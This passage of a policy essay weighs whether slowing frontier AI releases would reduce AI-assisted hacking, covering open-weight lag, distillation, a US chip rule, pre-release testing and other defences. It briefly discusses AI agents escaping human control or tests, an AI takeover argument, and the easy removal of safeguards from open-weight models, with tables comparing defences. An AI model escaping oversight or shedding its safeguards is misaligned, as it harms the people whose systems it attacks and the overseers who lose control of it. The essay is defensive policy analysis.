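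Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One suspect downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched the code for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in it. The suspect used these keys, and others collected from the code-sharing site GitHub, to break into the systems of most of their known victims. An attacker who finds a working key doesn't need a model that can discover new flaws.

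Anthropic can only report the misuse it notices, and its restrictions probably explain part of the pattern. Fable has strong filters, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. Even so, the attackers did a lot of damage without either model.

A slowdown that began today would leave all these older models on sale. Any benefit would come months later, and only from holding back models that companies have not yet released. For example, if Anthropic had held back the Opus models of early 2026, attackers would have had weaker tools that summer.

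Testing the next model doesn't change an old one either, but auditing a company might improve the safeguards on its existing models. An auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could have asked why safeguards so rarely flagged the attacker OALABS studied. Better safeguards would protect people from misuse of closed models, but no auditor can improve the monitoring of a copy on a criminal's own server.

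### A five-month lag and a six-month slowdown

Suppose a closed model that can carry out a new kind of attack would normally come out on 1 January, and open-weight developers would match it five months later, within the measured range of four to seven months. Now suppose American companies agree to a slowdown that delays the closed model by six months. The table shows what happens if open-weight developers are delayed by six months, three months or not at all.

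| | Closed model | Open-weight match | Extra wait for criminals | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 1 January | 1 June | None | 5 months |
| All of the delay passes on | 1 July | 1 December | 6 months | 5 months |
| Half passes on | 1 July | 1 September | 3 months | 2 months |
| None passes on | 1 July | 1 June | None | None |

If open-weight developers progress by copying closed models, they would have nothing new to copy until July. Criminals would then wait six months longer, and defenders would still have five months with the closed model.

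If open-weight developers advance on their own, they release a model on 1 June that can carry out the attack, and the slowdown has no effect on when criminals get that ability. The slowdown also removes the defenders' head start, because anyone can download this model a month before the closed one comes out.

More generally, if a share *s* of the delay passes on, the head start is 5 − 6(1 − *s*) months. Defenders have a head start only if *s* is more than one sixth, and it is at most the original five months, which happens when both sides are slowed equally. Postponing an attack is still useful, since people can use the extra time to install fixes.

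Delaying only the general release would work better against crime. If a company finished the model in January and gave it to selected defenders immediately, they would have five months even if open-weight developers made progress without copying it. If those developers could not copy the model until its public release in July, defenders would have 11 months. The company would have to keep the model secure until then, and the risk of unsanctioned hacking during its internal use would remain.

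### How much open-weight developers copy

Developers can copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, in which they send it many questions and tasks, collect its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when competitors distil its models without permission, because they gain the models' abilities much faster and more cheaply than they could develop them, and the copies lack Anthropic's safeguards.

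In September, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). China's commerce ministry says American officials' accusations of large-scale distillation have no factual or legal basis, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

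Even if Anthropic's count is right, it doesn't show how much the copying helped. Z.ai's recent delay is better evidence. The company missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

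In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation matters less than it used to. It helps most at an early stage after pretraining, when a model learns to imitate roughly a million good answers. Much of the work comes later, especially reinforcement learning, which contributes a growing share of the finished model's ability. Lambert thinks using a model as expensive as Fable during reinforcement learning would cost too much and wouldn't help much.

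The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, either. Lambert says developers of fully open models have often learned more from a smaller one, and he expects good open-weight models to reduce the need for Claude or GPT. He also points out that Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

Some people with no obvious reason to defend Chinese companies agree with him about Kimi K3. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain its performance, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models". Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another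 six months.

Copying could matter more for difficult hacking than these general results suggest. Lambert thinks distillation is probably most useful when a model moves into a subject where American companies are far ahead. Attacks on web browsers may be such a subject, since Kimi K3 could not fully exploit any of the 41 flaws in the joint British and American test. A developer with access to a model that could exploit them would have useful examples for training its own.

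According to The News International, DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag behind the best American models would grow from 3–6 months to about 9 months if they lost all access to distillation. If they are right, Chinese developers can continue to develop models without distillation, but they would be further behind.

If the lag in the worked example were nine months instead, open-weight developers would match the new closed model on 1 October, three months after its delayed release, even if they advanced alone. Blocking distillation would therefore preserve some of the defenders' head start during a slowdown. But the nine-month estimate is only a rough guide, because it comes from one company's staff and reached the public second-hand.

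Open-weight developers would probably keep advancing on their own. Copying American models saves them time, but they have enough skill to keep improving without those models. It is less certain that they have enough computing power.

### The November chip rule

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell line, and would need more to train a larger successor, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*. US law stopped Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips, but apparently not from renting them abroad, as Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* explained.

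The US Commerce Department restricted this practice on 19 November. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a cluster between connected sites. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence.

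The limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The News International. That is little computing power for a company training a frontier model. Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major models from the usual six months to a year. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times.

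If Moonshot's next major model arrived six months late, anyone waiting to misuse it would wait as long as in the most favourable version of the slowdown example, without American companies having to slow down. But the reports rely on unnamed people, and another developer could release a comparable model in the meantime if it had enough chips.

Developers may also learn to do more with less computing power. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models with two to three trillion. If that is right, a fixed limit on chips will hold developers back less as their methods improve. China could also make more of its own chips.

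Chip controls do very little about models people have already downloaded. Moonshot recommends at least 64 Nvidia H20 chips to run Kimi K3, which is far below the rule's limit because the H20 is much weaker than the H100. The rule also doesn't cover criminals who rent chips in Europe. The Commerce Department's export control office (BIS, 2026) presented the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing chip restrictions, so any reduction in crime would be a side effect.

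### Testing open-weight models before release

Mandatory testing could reduce hacking more than a chip rule, because a developer would have to keep a dangerous model's weights private. But most of the proposed testing laws are poorly suited to reducing hacking with available models.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI to include any model up to a year behind the best, which covers the leading open-weight models. But many of the checks they recommend work best when a company runs its own model. For example, auditors can keep monitoring how customers use Claude through Anthropic's service, whereas after a developer publishes a model's weights, auditors can monitor only the use that still passes through that developer.

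The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement and New York's law leave another gap because they cover only companies with revenue above a threshold. A company that publishes its model's weights may stay below the threshold because other businesses can sell access to the same model. Many businesses began offering Kimi K3 after Moonshot published the weights, according to Tom's Hardware. A threshold based on what the model can do would address this gap better.

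Testing requirements would be hardest to enforce on the leading open-weight developers, because they are Chinese. Congress could forbid American companies to host or sell models that had not passed a test, and developers that wanted American customers might then cooperate. US officials have also threatened Chinese developers with sanctions over distillation. But neither measure would delete the copies people had already downloaded, and a developer could still publish the weights in China.

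*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no shared standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to publish, so one company could release a model that another would consider too dangerous. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release, but following it is voluntary. When the paper was written in July 2025, China's rules for generative AI dealt mainly with matters such as content and intellectual property.

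China may impose stricter controls itself. In July, Uren reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on open-weight models, and he doubted that it would keep tolerating powerful models whose safeguards anyone can easily remove. A Chinese requirement would affect Moonshot and Z.ai much more directly than an American one would.

Testing could keep a model from attackers only if it happened before the developer published the weights. Defenders could use AISI's July results for GLM-5.2 as a warning, but attackers had been able to download the model since June.

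Testers would also have to prepare the model as attackers would, by first undoing its training to refuse harmful requests, then retraining it on examples of hacking and connecting it to good software tools. They should also try to restore any abilities the developer had tried to remove, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits. A test of the model as delivered, with its refusals intact, would show little about what a determined criminal could do with it.

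Testers could then compare the result with models that people can already download. If the new model is no better at hacking, holding it back would achieve little. But if it were the first open-weight model that could reliably take over Chrome by exploiting difficult flaws, the developer would have good reason to wait while browser makers fixed as many of them as possible.

The standard would have to be stricter for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. The developer has to consider what people might do with the model years later, using training methods and tools that don't exist yet. Özcan and colleagues therefore want developers to release models in tiers, widening access only when they have credible evidence that it is safe.

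### Whether a slowdown is meant to reduce crime

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that they never expected it to stop ordinary criminals. Amodei's main concerns in September were AI that improves itself and groups of agents that escape human control. The most capable models are likely to pose these dangers first, and their weights are not public. A criminal who downloads a model also lacks the researchers and thousands of chips needed to build a better one.

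The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a related point about the chance of an AI takeover. It estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open-weight ones. It argues that if the closed models are safe, they can warn people about dangerous open-weight models and help them prepare before those models arrive.

The reply is a good answer to the complaint that a slowdown would not reduce crime, since it makes sense to judge a policy mainly by the problem it is meant to solve. Stopping the affected work at OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though it would not have hindered the man who used Claude and Codex to breach 14 companies.

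But open-weight models also affect the risk of losing control of AI. If their developers kept advancing while others slowed down, a long enough slowdown would erase the others' lead, which would otherwise give people time to prepare. The first model able to do most AI research might then come from a developer that had not slowed down, and anyone might be able to download it. A user could also carelessly give it a task that led to something like Amodei's botnet, and no company could switch off every copy.

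A short slowdown would give open-weight developers little time to catch up. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced for its next model, would leave about three and a half months of a five-month lead even if no open-weight developer slowed down. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is much longer than that lead, so it would require open-weight developers to slow down too, or governments to restrict those developers' computing power.

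Supporters also can't treat crime as entirely separate from their proposals, because Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models is meant to keep hacking abilities from criminals. The pause may well do so for those models, but a slowdown can't reduce break-ins within a month, even if a politician promises voters that it will.

### Measures that reach available models

Several other measures would affect models that criminals already have, or would give defenders access to future models first. The table compares these measures with slowing and testing.

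| Measure | Unsanctioned hacking | Older closed models | Existing open weights | Future open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow closed models | Helps if companies fix faults in the meantime | No effect | No effect | Delays them if developers rely on copying |
| Test new models | Helps if tests cover internal use | No effect | No effect | Helps if foreign developers must comply |
| Monitor older closed models | No effect | Helps | No effect | Makes copying harder |
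| Withdraw older closed models | No effect | Stops their use, but attackers can switch | No effect | Little effect |
| Check customers | No effect | Helps, except with stolen accounts | No effect | Makes copying harder |
| Stage releases | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Gives defenders a head start |
| Limit hosting | No effect | No effect | Helps with the largest models | Helps with the largest models |
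| Control chips | No effect | No effect | Almost no effect | Probably delays them |
| Patch faster | Gives escaped agents fewer ways in | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Arrest hackers | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Helps |

If a company withdrew an older closed model to stop people misusing it, many attackers could move to an open-weight model that nobody can monitor. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, already does about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. Honest customers would also lose the old model. In most cases a company would do better to keep offering the model and monitor its use more closely, because the company can then find attackers, close their accounts and warn victims.

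Checking customers would make it harder for a banned attacker to open a new account, or for anyone to open large numbers of accounts for distillation. But attackers can use someone else's account. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, according to Anthropic, attackers stole an AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A check when the account was opened would not have caught this. The company would have had to notice that a legitimate customer's account was suddenly being used very differently.

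Staged release would help most if developers based the delay on how long repairs take. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would have covered only a fifth of the 71 days PHP's developers needed for their repair. Giving defenders the model privately and publishing the weights after the most urgent repairs would help more, but the developer would lose some of the advantage of releasing first.

Limits on hosting could affect the largest existing open-weight models. Most criminals would have to rent the 64 chips that Kimi K3 needs, or pay a company that already runs the model. Governments could require such companies to check their customers and look for signs of hacking. But these rules would have to apply in many countries, and attackers could switch to smaller models that run on their own computers.

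Websites that distribute models could also remove altered versions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open-weight models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed. Taking these down would inconvenience beginners, but it would not stop a determined attacker for long, because removing safeguards takes little skill or money.

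Faster patching works against every kind of model, including agents that escape from a test. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that defence is the only long-term solution, because other developers will soon match any model that a government blocks. They want the US government to measure how exposed the country's systems are, test them under attack and help them recover faster. Instead, the government has cut the resources of CISA, the civilian agency responsible for cyber defence.

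Ji and Lohn are right that AI companies can't do this work alone. A model can write a patch for a water company, but someone has to make sure that installing it doesn't stop the pumps. Much critical infrastructure is fragile and understaffed, and operators can't simply turn it off for repairs. Delaying criminals' access to a stronger model by a few months could still be valuable if a government used the time for this work.

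Law enforcement can also stop an attacker without knowing which model they used. In July a British court sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years each for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024. The US Justice Department links the group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Uren notes that security firms believed a few key members were responsible for much of the group's activity, so a few arrests could reduce it substantially.

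AI may make arrests less effective. Police can disrupt a group that depends on a few skilled organisers by arresting them, but an AI agent can do much of the organisers' work for someone with little experience. Police would then have more people to find, although inexperienced attackers, like the one OALABS studied, may also be easier to catch. Arrests are much less of a threat to state hackers, such as the Russian group Anthropic described, because their own governments are unlikely to hand them over.
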